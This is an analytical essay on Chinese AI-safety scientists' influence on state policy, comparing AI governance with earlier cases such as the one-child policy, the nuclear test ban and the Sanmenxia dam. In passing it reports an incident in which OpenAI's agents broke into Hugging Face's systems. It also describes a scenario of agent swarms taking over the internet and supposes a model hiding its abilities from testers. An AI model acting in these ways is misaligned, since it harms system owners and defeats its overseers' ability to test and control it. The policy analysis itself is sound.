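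Outsiders did influence the CAC in this case, but they wanted a looser rule, and China's leaders were already worried about falling behind the United States. Their success is therefore weak evidence about the chances of scientists who want a stricter one. The delay before the final text is more encouraging for those scientists. Chinese companies held back their chatbots for months while the CAC finished the rules, and released several major products once the rules took effect, according to the Singaporean broadcaster CNA. The state was willing to slow an industry it wanted to catch up because it had not yet settled how to control what chatbots told people. There is no publicly known case of officials slowing the industry because a model might escape human control.

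### Targets for adoption, none for safety

In August 2025 the State Council's AI+ plan called for the adoption rate of new intelligent devices and AI agents to pass 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, according to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026), written for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank. Cowhig's *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* describes AI+ as an umbrella strategy covering the economy, government, research and daily life, with no single budget or technology.

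The State Council's plan did include a passage on safety, which mentioned opaque models, false output and discriminatory algorithms, and called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. But it set no numerical targets for safety, so Beijing can rank its officials by how fast AI spreads in their province and has no equivalent score for safety. The plan includes neither the scientists' one-third spending target nor their demand that developers prove a model safe.

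Their next joint statement with foreign colleagues mostly avoided the conflict. In London in April 2026, they asked for models that reached dangerous levels of cyber capability to be tested and, where necessary, delayed. That would affect a few very capable models, so Beijing could agree and still meet its adoption targets with ordinary ones. The signatories may have framed the request this way to make it acceptable, or they may not regard ordinary adoption as dangerous.

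Safety and growth are more likely to conflict over agents. Regulators were still drafting the compulsory standard on agent safety a year after the State Council had set its targets, and the first deadline is 2027. Meanwhile, people had started using agents on their own. In *China is scared of AI*, Chan (2026) mentions OpenClaw, an agent tool that many Chinese users downloaded that year, when discussing why Beijing has begun to pay more attention to AI and cybersecurity. If most agents failed a test in the new standard, officials would have to postpone either enforcement or the 2027 target. Lee notes that local officials have their own incentives to demonstrate adoption, so they would probably postpone enforcement first.

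### Open models divide the scientists too

Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can't shut down their copies, although the Oxford signatories wanted any system that crossed a red line to be shut down. The London signatories asked developers to filter dangerous biological knowledge out of the training data for open-weight models.

Some of the Chinese signatories nevertheless favor open models. The BBC reported that Fu Ying and Bengio disagreed about this on a public panel in Paris in February 2025, a few weeks after DeepSeek had startled the industry with a model that anyone could download. Fu argued that openness makes AI safer because more people can find and fix faults, and that the secrecy of the big American companies makes people nervous. Bengio replied that criminals can misuse open models, but conceded that outsiders could find problems in DeepSeek's model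 more easily than in ChatGPT.

Both had a point, because they were talking about different dangers. Outside inspection helps against hidden faults but doesn't stop a terrorist who has the same files as the inspectors. Fu's position also suited a government whose companies were winning users abroad with free models, though that doesn't prove she was following instructions. Xue had defended open source in March 2024, well before DeepSeek's success, and signed the red lines that same month.

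In Shanghai in July 2026, Xi repeated China's commitment to open-source AI. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China told DigiChina that some people had expected him to retreat because frontier models cost so much to train that companies need to charge for them, and because stronger open models are riskier to release. But she thought open models gave China a rare chance to make other countries depend on its technology. According to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, roughly 70 per cent of the derivative models on Hugging Face are now built on Chinese models.

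Chinese companies also defend openness on security grounds, and events in July strengthened their case. CNA reported that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents because more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful. But Chinese standards experts have worried about the abuse of open models since at least 2025, according to Carnegie Endowment's analysis of the second version of TC260's framework.

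Xi's support for open source did not rule out limits. Schaefer expected more testing before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies may publish. She also thought a major security incident could turn Beijing against open releases altogether. In that case, she expected it to close itself off rather than share what had happened, much as it did with COVID-19.

The Commerce Ministry's proposed export controls on the largest models could restrict open releases sooner. That would give the scientists part of what they had asked for, but it would be poor evidence of their influence. Before the ministry published its proposal, Rebecca Arcesati told DigiChina that talk of such restrictions might reflect fear of losing technology as much as concern about how models behave. Better evidence would be a rule that blocked downloads of a model with dangerous biological knowledge but not of equally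 valuable, harmless ones. The scientists' public reactions won't be much help, because few people in Yao's position would criticise a speech by Xi, whatever they thought of it.

### The call to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower development of frontier AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him. Amodei wrote that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months unless researchers slowed down. He said the world would need China's cooperation to control the pace. But he warned that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger, and wanted the United States to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China.

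Two days later, when a reporter asked about the essay, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). State newspapers were harsher. Global Times saw a plan to contain China, and China Daily compared the American companies to a club that had written its membership rules before saying who was invited.

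Because Amodei had combined the slowdown with chip controls, the ministry could condemn the package without discussing whether anyone should slow down. Even a scientist in Beijing who wanted a slowdown might have disliked this version of it. But party writers had already addressed whether to slow down. In July, after the Hugging Face break-in, the website of Qiushi, the party's main theory journal, carried Zhong Yan's *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026), whose title asks who should take the blame for AI that may slip out of control. Zhong accepted that more and more people see loss of control as a real danger, but wrote that China should on no account refuse to develop AI and should instead govern it faster while developing it. Five days earlier, *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026), by the site's own commentator, had expanded on Xi's comparison of AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily,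 and had argued that stability without speed is stagnation.

Chan says Chinese companies see no emergency that would justify slowing down, because they have less computing power and think the moment when AI rapidly improves itself is still far off. They are trying to go faster to close the gap with American models.

Several of the Chinese scientists had earlier gone further than their government on this question. Zeng and Huang had signed the pause letter, though Huang later turned against the idea. Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue had called in Science for governments to be ready to halt development. In January 2026 the party's newspaper published a dialogue with Zeng about why the world was paying attention to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability (People's Daily's *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (2026)).

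When reporters asked Brian Tse about the dispute in September, he said Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but differ in how they frame and rank them. He neither endorsed the slowdown nor repeated the ministry's complaint. Xiao Qian, a deputy director of Fu's centre who also helps to run Xue's institute, argued in Foreign Policy that Washington and Beijing were starting to agree that AI safety matters. She cited recent public remarks on general AI by the heads of DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, who stressed safety evaluation and responsible deployment. She wants the two governments to manage shared risks while they continue to compete, according to the translation that Tsinghua CISS published on 3 September. A Chinese diplomat could say the same, but her article came out shortly before Amodei's essay, so it can't have been a reply to him.

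Of the seven people introduced at the start, CNA quoted only Tse on the dispute. The others may have commented too, and silence would not have meant that they agreed with Guo. CNA's account also doesn't cover "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter from July 2026, so it doesn't show whether anyone at a Chinese company signed. A signature from an engineer at DeepSeek or Alibaba would be strong evidence of conviction, because signing could be risky. That risk would also have given many people who agreed with the letter good reason not to sign, so the absence of such names would be only weak evidence of disagreement.

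### Is the real debate about control and speed?

Lee thinks the main tension in China is between control and speed. The party wants AI to spread quickly but fears losing control of information, data and social order. She argues that foreigners mistakenly look for the American debate between safety and speed, in which people argue about how much evidence a developer should have before releasing a model.

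Her best evidence is an essay by Chen Yixin, the Minister of State Security, in a magazine that the CAC runs. It appeared online the day after Amodei's. Chen listed six kinds of AI risk, beginning with political security. He warned that hostile forces could use faked recordings and automated accounts to wage what he called public-opinion warfare, and that a convincing fake of a senior leader could cause unrest. He also warned that foreign spies could use AI to collect state data and trade secrets, that attackers could use it to find weaknesses in computer systems, and that countries with a lead in AI could monopolise technical standards. Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) found no mention of the American calls to slow down and no sign that he had timed the essay to answer them. Chen wanted stronger party leadership, tighter control of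 data and online information, better monitoring and more Chinese technology, but he did not ask for slower development.

Lee finds the same division in the bureaucracy. She puts the CAC and the security ministry on the side of control, and the NDRC and MIIT on the side of speed. In her reading of their published doctrine, the armed forces offer little support for restraint either, and adopting AI has been one of their formal goals since 2019. The scientists who worry about frontier risk belong to a third group with much less power. She thinks companies respond to this balance by giving catastrophic risks lower priority than political content, because a developer can lose its business if its chatbot says the wrong thing about politics.

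Other evidence fits her view. *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank treated loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it considered the danger unlikely in the near term. NDTV's *As US Warns Of AI Risks, China Calls It 'Fear Marketing'* reports that Chinese law does not require companies to test whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It also cites Concordia AI's finding that only five of China's ten leading AI companies reported any safety evaluation results between June 2025 and May 2026.

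Chen's essay supports the argument less than it seems to. He runs an intelligence agency, and his counterparts in most countries would also start with threats from hostile foreigners. The science minister might have started with something else. The two camps also overlap, as Lee admits. The NDRC and MIIT, which she places in the camp that favors speed, joined the CAC in May 2026 in telling developers to guard against agents getting out of control.

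On the Trivium podcast, Schaefer argued more directly that Beijing does take safety seriously and rejects only the premise that China's own progress is the problem. On this view, the September dispute is evidence of distrust between governments, but not much evidence of how Chinese officials view AI itself. That would also explain how Guo could attack Amodei and call for safeguards against runaway AI in the same month.

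In November, after Lee had written, Qiushi published a much starker warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet. Some readers took the warning as the journal's own opinion rather than a change of policy, and it did not call for a slowdown. Some Chinese developers also seem less sure than Chan suggests that self-improving AI is a long way off. Zhipu AI, for example, wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

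Lee's account still describes the state's priorities better than its critics do, since none of them can cite a case where officials accepted slower AI development to prevent loss of control. But she underrates how much concern about political control can overlap with concern about losing control of AI. A regulator that can order a company to shut down a chatbot over politics can also order it to shut down a dangerous agent, and the scientists can use the party's desire for control to argue for that power.

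But this kind of control has a limit that the party, in its confidence, tends to overlook. Lily Kuo writes in The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by pulling the plug, blacking out the internet and arresting those responsible. That might work for a system running in a Chinese data centre that officials know about, but it would not work for an open-weight Chinese model on thousands of computers abroad, or for one that had hidden its abilities from its testers. Convincing officials of this may be the most useful thing the scientists can do, and they can do it without criticising the party.

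### What open dissent achieved in the United States

Chinese scientists' inability to protest is not enough to explain why China refused to slow down, because the American government also refused, even though Americans protested loudly. The heads of leading companies publicly asked for restraint, and Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic to warn people about extinction. Thezvi's newsletter *AI #189* mentions another resignation, a day of testimony in New York City, and the firing of three OpenAI safety employees. It is not established that OpenAI fired them for speaking out, but if it did, people in America are also punished for dissent, though much less severely than in China.

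Trump called the efforts to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy". Before he met Xi in Washington, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI exactly where it was and that China took the same position. Afterwards he told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" because it led China by at least a year and he intended to keep that lead (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

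Freedom to dissent was therefore not enough to slow development, even with chief executives among the dissenters. Yao might have lost the same argument even if he had been free to make it in public. Public protest did no better than private advice, so the reliance on private advice can't fully explain the Chinese result.

The comparison can't show that dissent is worthless, partly because the two governments' refusals influenced each other. Trump cited the race with China as his reason to continue. Chinese officials point to American attempts to hold China back. Washington gave them another example on 16 November by restricting remote access to advanced chips, as Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) noted. Each government's refusal made the other's easier to defend. A protest movement in one country might achieve more if the other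 country had one too.

It was also too early to judge in September. On 20 November, a day after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Trump announced that he and Xi would agree on "joint guardrails" for AI, because superintelligence might be "too super". He gave no details. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) called this a new move for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China win. By then technical outages had led him to replace the White House's cyber director, and midterm voters from both parties had opposed unlimited growth in data centres. The dissenters may have helped change his mind, but the outages and the election could have been enough on their own.

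Researchers can at least investigate the American case, because the essays, resignations and refusals are public and dated. If the guardrails turn out to resemble something Amodei or Coxon asked for, they can check who asked first. Xi had wanted AI under human control for years before Trump came to support guardrails, but nobody outside the Chinese political system knows whether a Chinese scientist ever asked Xi to accept a slower pace as well.

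## What do earlier cases of Chinese scientists and state policy show?

Older disputes between Chinese scientists and the state are easier to judge than the one over AI, because the outcomes are known and some of the people involved have since described what happened. The five cases here concern population, nuclear tests, climate, a dam and an epidemic. In each, a scientist with foreign training or foreign colleagues advised the state, opposed it or bypassed it, and people still disagree about what caused the result.

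### A missile scientist plans the population

Of the five cases, the one-child policy looks most like a scientist changing national policy. That scientist, Song Jian, was an expert on missile guidance. In the spring of 1975 he arrived unannounced with a Chinese delegation at a Dutch technical university in Twente, where the mathematician Geert Jan Olsder showed him round. When they ran out of things to talk about, Olsder took him to the campus bar and described his own group's work on population growth, according to Waning's *How the Chinese one-child policy sprouted by chance at the UT*. The group had imagined an island with no migration and the wrong mix of ages, such as too many old people, and asked how to correct the mix.

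Olsder and Strijbos, in *Population Planning; a Distributed Time Optimal Control Problem*, treated population planning as an engineering problem. An equation describes how the number of people of each age changes over time, and the planner controls the birth rate. The task is to find the birth rates that move the population from its present mix of ages to a desired one as quickly as possible. A missile engineer would have found this familiar, because he also looks for the inputs that bring a moving object to its target.

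Song met Olsder again at a conference in Helsinki in 1978. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh (2003) traced the core ideas of the one-child policy to Western science, especially to the Club of Rome, which had warned in 1972 that growth would soon reach the earth's limits. In *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005), she argued that Song boldly and arbitrarily modified this work, then persuaded China's leaders that limiting everyone to one child was the only solution.

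Song's position in defence science gave him the standing and equipment that ordinary population experts lacked. Liang Zhongtang, who opposed the one-child policy from inside the system, met Song at a conference in Chengdu in 1979. Liang told Marketplace (2010) that Song could calculate a century of population figures within an hour, when hardly anyone had a computer.

Song's group claimed that China, which already had nearly a billion people, should ideally have 700 million or fewer in about 2080. Song and an economist also warned that the population was on course to reach 4.26 billion by 2080, according to an opinion article in the Taipei Times (2026). The highest projections assumed that women would keep having three children each, although the birth rate had been falling fast for years.

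### Did Song persuade the leaders or supply their reasons?

Specialists disagree about how much of the policy was Song's doing. White's *China's Population Policy In Historical Context* (2016) says that the scientists persuaded Deng Xiaoping despite using faulty and inadequate data. The publisher's description of Greenhalgh's *Just One Child* goes further, claiming that a handful of aerospace engineers "hijacked" population policymaking.

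In *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy*, Whyte, Wang and Cai (2015) argue that China's leaders were already moving toward a one-child limit. From the early 1970s the state had enforced limits of two children in cities and three in the countryside, often by coercion. The average number of children per woman fell from almost six in 1970 to 2.7 or 2.8 by the end of the decade. After Mao Zedong's death, his successors wanted incomes per person to grow faster, and in 1978 they began to consider a limit of one child. Whyte (2015) writes in *The True History of China's Disastrous One-Child Policy* that Song then gave the planned campaign a "supposedly scientific justification".

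The timing supports the critics. According to the Taipei Times, Vice Premier Chen Muhua proposed the one-child policy in 1979 with the support of Deng and Chen Yun. Several provinces began restricting couples to one child late that year, as *Only Children and Low Family Size Ideals* notes. Song's projections did not reach the top leaders until early 1980, and the party announced the national policy in an open letter on 25 September.

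Song therefore didn't give the leaders the idea, but he may well have made the policy stricter and faster. They had a milder option, since Western demographers later calculated that China could have met its population target for 2000 by keeping the two-child limit and setting a minimum marriage age of 25. A forecast of 4 billion people would have made that option look reckless. This middle view is partly a guess, because Whyte and colleagues say the record of how the leaders decided remains unclear. Olsder also believes the policy would have come without him, though he has an obvious reason to hope so.

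The case shows that giving scientists more influence can do harm. In 1983 alone, Chinese doctors carried out about 53 million abortions, sterilisations and insertions of contraceptive devices, many of them against the woman's will. Rural resistance and reports of parents killing baby girls helped push the party to relax the rule in the countryside in 1984. Song had excellent access to officials and relied on fashionable foreign science, but much of his advice was wrong. Officials could not check his calculations, and critics such as Liang lacked his access.

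### Learning, adaptation and the test ban

Nuclear arms control is the closest precedent for the AI dialogues. In the late 1980s a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences began regular private talks with Chinese scientists, some of whom worked on nuclear weapons. In September 1996 China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which forbids all nuclear explosions. Supporters of scientific dialogue see a connection between the talks and China's decision to sign.

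According to *Rebuilding Bilateral Consensus* (Medeiros, 2001), American and Chinese officials began discussing arms control in the early 1980s, shortly after the two countries established diplomatic relations. The scientists therefore did not introduce the subject, but their talks helped create a group of Chinese experts who understood both the weapons and the treaties. When negotiations on the test ban began in 1994, China needed people who could tell its leaders what it would give up under a ban and whether other countries could cheat.

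The political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston divided such changes into learning and adaptation in a 1996 article, "Learning versus adaptation". Leaders learn when they change their basic beliefs about what makes their country secure. They might decide, for instance, that limits on everyone's weapons protect China better than more Chinese weapons would. Leaders adapt when they keep their old beliefs but change tactics because circumstances reward it. Johnston judged that most of the change in Chinese arms control policy up to then looked like adaptation.

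Johnston's article came out in January, eight months before China signed the test-ban treaty, so it can't settle why China signed. The signature is harder to explain as simple self-interest. China had carried out 45 nuclear tests and the United States more than a thousand, so a ban would preserve a large American lead in experience. Johnston later put more weight on China's concern for its image, since almost every other country wanted the treaty and China did not want to be the one that blocked it. That explanation could hold even if no one in Beijing had changed their mind about security.

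The timing also suggests that Chinese leaders were reluctant to give up testing. China tested six more times during the negotiations, the last on 29 July 1996, and signed the treaty on 24 September, the day it opened for signature. Its weapons designers may simply have finished the tests they needed most by then. Neither China nor the United States has ratified the treaty, and it is still not in force.

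China has announced no nuclear test since 1996, even though the US Senate rejected the test ban treaty in 1999. Thirty years of restraint would fit learning, because the leaders kept to the ban after some of the diplomatic reward had gone. It would also fit adaptation, because if China tested openly, the United States could do the same and might gain more. American officials have accused China of small secret tests.

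Better evidence is hard to get. *The Minimum Means of Reprisal*, a dissertation on Chinese nuclear policy, describes the leaders' inner deliberations as "only barely perceptible", so researchers depend partly on people who took part in the dialogues. *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability* (2019), for example, draws on official statements, Chinese experts' writings and American analysts who meet those experts regularly. These analysts know a great deal, but they are also likely to think their meetings matter.

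Scientific contacts were fragile too. American and Chinese weapons laboratories started their own exchange in the mid-1990s, partly to work on ways to verify agreements. It ended within a few years amid American accusations of Chinese spying.

In AI, learning would mean that Chinese leaders came to see a very capable Chinese model as a danger to China, while adaptation would mean that they backed safety statements because doing so was useful abroad. Leaders could give the same speeches about human control in either case, so only restraint that required a real sacrifice would distinguish learning from adaptation.

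### A climate target from Tsinghua

On 22 September 2020 Xi Jinping told the United Nations General Assembly that China would aim to peak its carbon dioxide emissions before 2030 and reach carbon neutrality before 2060. Carbon neutrality means removing as much carbon dioxide from the air as the country still emits. The 2060 goal surprised most foreign governments.

Tsinghua University's climate institute, led by Xie Zhenhua, was coordinating a study of China's long-term emissions by more than a dozen Chinese institutions. Xie had been China's chief climate negotiator and knew his American and European counterparts well. Energy modellers elsewhere at Tsinghua had spent years developing their methods with colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

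Models of this kind start from assumptions about economic growth and the future price of technologies. Researchers then set a limit on emissions and calculate the cheapest mix of energy sources that would meet it. The results can show what a target for 2050 would require compared with one for 2060. A leader who wanted to announce a date would need that kind of advice, though it wouldn't settle whether to act on climate change at all.

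Tsinghua's institute presented its results in October, three weeks after Xi's speech. The research could still have influenced the speech if Xie had shown officials earlier drafts. Leaders could also have settled on a pledge first and then wanted researchers to confirm that it was feasible.

Xi had other reasons to adopt a stronger climate target. The European Union was pressing China for one and planning a charge on carbon-intensive imports. The United States was about to leave the Paris climate agreement, so Xi could make China look responsible by comparison. Chinese companies already dominated solar panel production and were strong in batteries. More electricity from domestic sources would also reduce China's dependence on imported oil and gas.

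The modellers most likely influenced the date and the planning more than the decision to act. Xi had already promised in 2014 that emissions would peak around 2030, so the modellers were helping him extend a policy he had chosen. The neutrality pledge also put off most of the cost, because its deadline was forty years away. In the years after the speech, Chinese authorities approved many new coal power stations.

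### Huang Wanli and the Yellow River

The hydrologist Huang Wanli opposed a large dam that China's leaders wanted to build at Sanmenxia on the Yellow River. The government planned the dam in the mid-1950s to a Soviet design, and it was a showpiece of the new state and its friendship with Moscow. Huang had studied at Cornell and earned his doctorate in Illinois before returning to China, and he taught at Tsinghua from 1953.

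In 1957 Huang told a meeting of experts that the dam would fail. He argued that the enormous amounts of silt carried by the Yellow River would settle behind the dam and raise the riverbed upstream, causing floods in the neighbouring province of Shaanxi. If the government insisted on building, he wanted engineers to at least leave openings at the base to flush the silt out later. Most of the other experts supported the plan.

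Engineers finished the dam in 1960, and silt began to fill the reservoir almost at once. The government had to rebuild the dam over the following years, partly by opening outlets near the base as Huang had recommended. The power station began operating only in the 1970s and was much smaller than planned.

By then the party had labelled Huang a "Rightist", an enemy of the revolution, and sent him to do hard labour. During the Cultural Revolution, Tsinghua students paraded him through the streets and beat him. The university's party committee cleared his name in February 1980.

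Huang may have been punished both for opposing the dam, which is the usual explanation, and for a satirical story he had published the same year. The story mocked Beijing's badly built roads and the officials who praised them, and it angered Mao. The party was also punishing hundreds of thousands of other intellectuals, most of whom had nothing to do with dams, so it is not certain that Huang's opposition to the dam was the cause.

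His treatment also reflects the Mao period. The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns* contrasts Mao, who put ideology above science and repeatedly persecuted scientists, with Deng, who made science the core of his plan for modernisation. Huang's later life fits this contrast. In the 1990s he wrote to the country's leaders opposing the Three Gorges dam on the Yangtze. They built it anyway, but they did not send him to a labour camp.

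### A genome released from Australia

In early January 2020 the virologist Zhang Yongzhen received a sample from a patient in Wuhan with an unexplained lung disease. On 3 January the National Health Commission told laboratories not to publish anything about the disease without permission. By 5 January Zhang's team in Shanghai had worked out the genome of a new coronavirus. His centre reported the finding to the commission that day and recommended precautions in public places.

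Several other Chinese laboratories had also sequenced the virus, but the government had not released their results. On 11 January Zhang agreed to let Edward Holmes, a colleague at the University of Sydney, put the genome online. Scientists elsewhere immediately began using it to design tests and vaccines. The next day the authorities closed Zhang's laboratory for "rectification", and China shared genome sequences with the world through official channels.

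Zhang and Holmes probably forced the government to publish the data sooner, but officials might have been about to release it anyway. The authorities gave no public explanation for the closure of Zhang's laboratory. The timing strongly suggests a punishment, but Zhang later denied that the laboratory had stayed closed for long. In 2024 he protested outside it after his institution told his team to leave. The institution said the building needed renovation for safety reasons.

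Zhang first advised officials through the proper channel, then went public when they did not release the result. Working with a foreign colleague, Holmes, mattered because Holmes could publish without asking a Chinese authority. None of the AI scientists has publicly done anything similar, and the consequences for Zhang may help explain why.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Fit with leaders' aims | Scientist's access | Cost to the state | Public or private advice | Result |
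|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-child policy, 1980 | Close: leaders wanted slower population growth | Very good: a leading missile scientist | Rural resistance; far heavier costs for families | Mostly private | Adopted; relaxed in the countryside from 1984 |
| Test ban, 1996 | Mixed: good for China's image, bad for its weapons programme | Good: some worked on the weapons | A permanent gap in testing experience | Private | Signed, not ratified |
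| Carbon neutrality, 2020 | Close: served industry, diplomacy and energy security | Very good: a former chief negotiator | Large, but spread over forty years | Private, with results published later | Adopted as a national goal |
| Sanmenxia dam, 1957 | Opposed: a showpiece project | Limited: one professor at an expert meeting | Giving up or redesigning the dam | At an official meeting | Rejected; adviser punished, dam rebuilt |
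| Coronavirus genome, 2020 | Mixed: helped fight the disease, weakened control of information | Moderate: a report to the health authorities | Loss of control over the news | Private, then public | Genome released; laboratory closed |

The cases tentatively suggest that scientists' advice succeeds when it serves an aim the leaders already hold and reaches them through people they trust. Song and Xie had both advantages, and Huang had neither. This is close to what the theories of expert influence discussed earlier predict.

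Zhang's case fits this pattern poorly, because he got the genome released, as he wanted, by going outside the trusted channel. In two cases described earlier, public anger also helped to win protections for delivery workers and to suspend the Nu River dams. Publicity can evidently work, but a scientist who uses it takes a personal risk that Xie never faced.

The test ban doesn't clearly fit either, because it served one of the leaders' aims and damaged another. Governments always have several aims, so an observer who knows the outcome can nearly always find one that matches it. To avoid circular reasoning, researchers need evidence of what leaders wanted before the advice reached them. Such evidence exists from 1978 for the population case and from 2014 for the climate case. For the test ban, nobody can tell which aim Chinese leaders put first except from their decision to sign.

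None of Song, Xie, Huang and Zhang combined good access with advice the leaders disliked, so their cases can't show whether access or welcome advice matters more. The case of Liang Zhongtang, an insider who argued against the one-child limit, partly fills this gap. In the 1980s he won permission for Yicheng, a small county in Shanxi province, to let couples have two children. The experiment went reasonably well, but national leaders ignored him for three decades, as Sixth Tone's *Pioneer of Two-Child Policy Ignored for Three Decades* recounts. His case suggests that an insider with unwelcome advice may get little more than a local trial.

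Five cases are too few to establish a rule, even if they all showed the same pattern. These five are famous because something dramatic happened, so they may not resemble ordinary cases of scientists advising the government. They also come from periods when China was run very differently, such as under Mao in 1957 and Xi in 2020. Five other cases, with more about dams or epidemics, might have suggested a different pattern.

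### How AI differs

The first difference is who would have to hold back. The Chinese state ran every part of its nuclear weapons programme, so once the leaders had agreed to stop testing, they could order it. Many separate companies build most of China's frontier AI models. They depend on the state for licences and credit, which gives officials a strong hold over them, but each has commercial reasons to release its next model quickly.

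Control is possible even when there are many actors. The party enforced birth limits on hundreds of millions of families. It could do so partly because in the 1970s it had put birth-planning workers in villages, workplaces and neighbourhoods and given local officials quotas to meet. White argues that the state could not have imposed a one-child limit without those earlier steps. The nearest equivalent in AI is the Cyberspace Administration's filing system, which already reaches developers but mainly checks content. If leaders suddenly decided to prevent loss of control of AI, they could use that system's offices and forms but would have few of the tests they needed.

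The commercial incentives for AI safety also differ from those in the nuclear and climate cases. Stopping nuclear tests cost China no export sales, and cutting emissions opened markets for Chinese solar panels and batteries. AI safety testing mostly delays products. It could become profitable if foreign customers refused to buy untested models, but the success of free Chinese models abroad suggests that few customers refuse them yet.

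Verification is the hardest problem. Seismometers can detect an underground nuclear explosion in another country, and satellites and fuel statistics give a rough check on emissions. But a dangerous AI training run may look like any other work in a large data centre, and anyone who has a model's files can copy them. Even a Chinese leader who fully accepted Yao's warnings would struggle to know whether an American company was keeping to an agreement. This makes restraint riskier, but it also gives scientists something to offer that diplomats can't. Seismologists spent decades learning to tell explosions from earthquakes before governments could agree to ban all nuclear tests. The Venice signatories asked for similar work on AI.

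The AI scientists also have more competition than Song did. He had computers when almost nobody else in the population debate did, so his rivals could not run the same calculations. Companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek have far more computing power than most university professors and employ their own experts, who can tell officials that the danger is distant. This weakens Yao's position, though it should also make it harder for one confident scientist to lead the government into a serious mistake.

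Officials sometimes dismiss loss of control over AI as speculative because it hasn't happened. Song's figures for 2080 were at least as speculative, and nobody could test them for a century. The leaders accepted them anyway, probably because the figures supported what they already wanted to do. If so, better evidence about AI may help the scientists less than they hope, unless they can also show officials that a safer course serves growth or political control.
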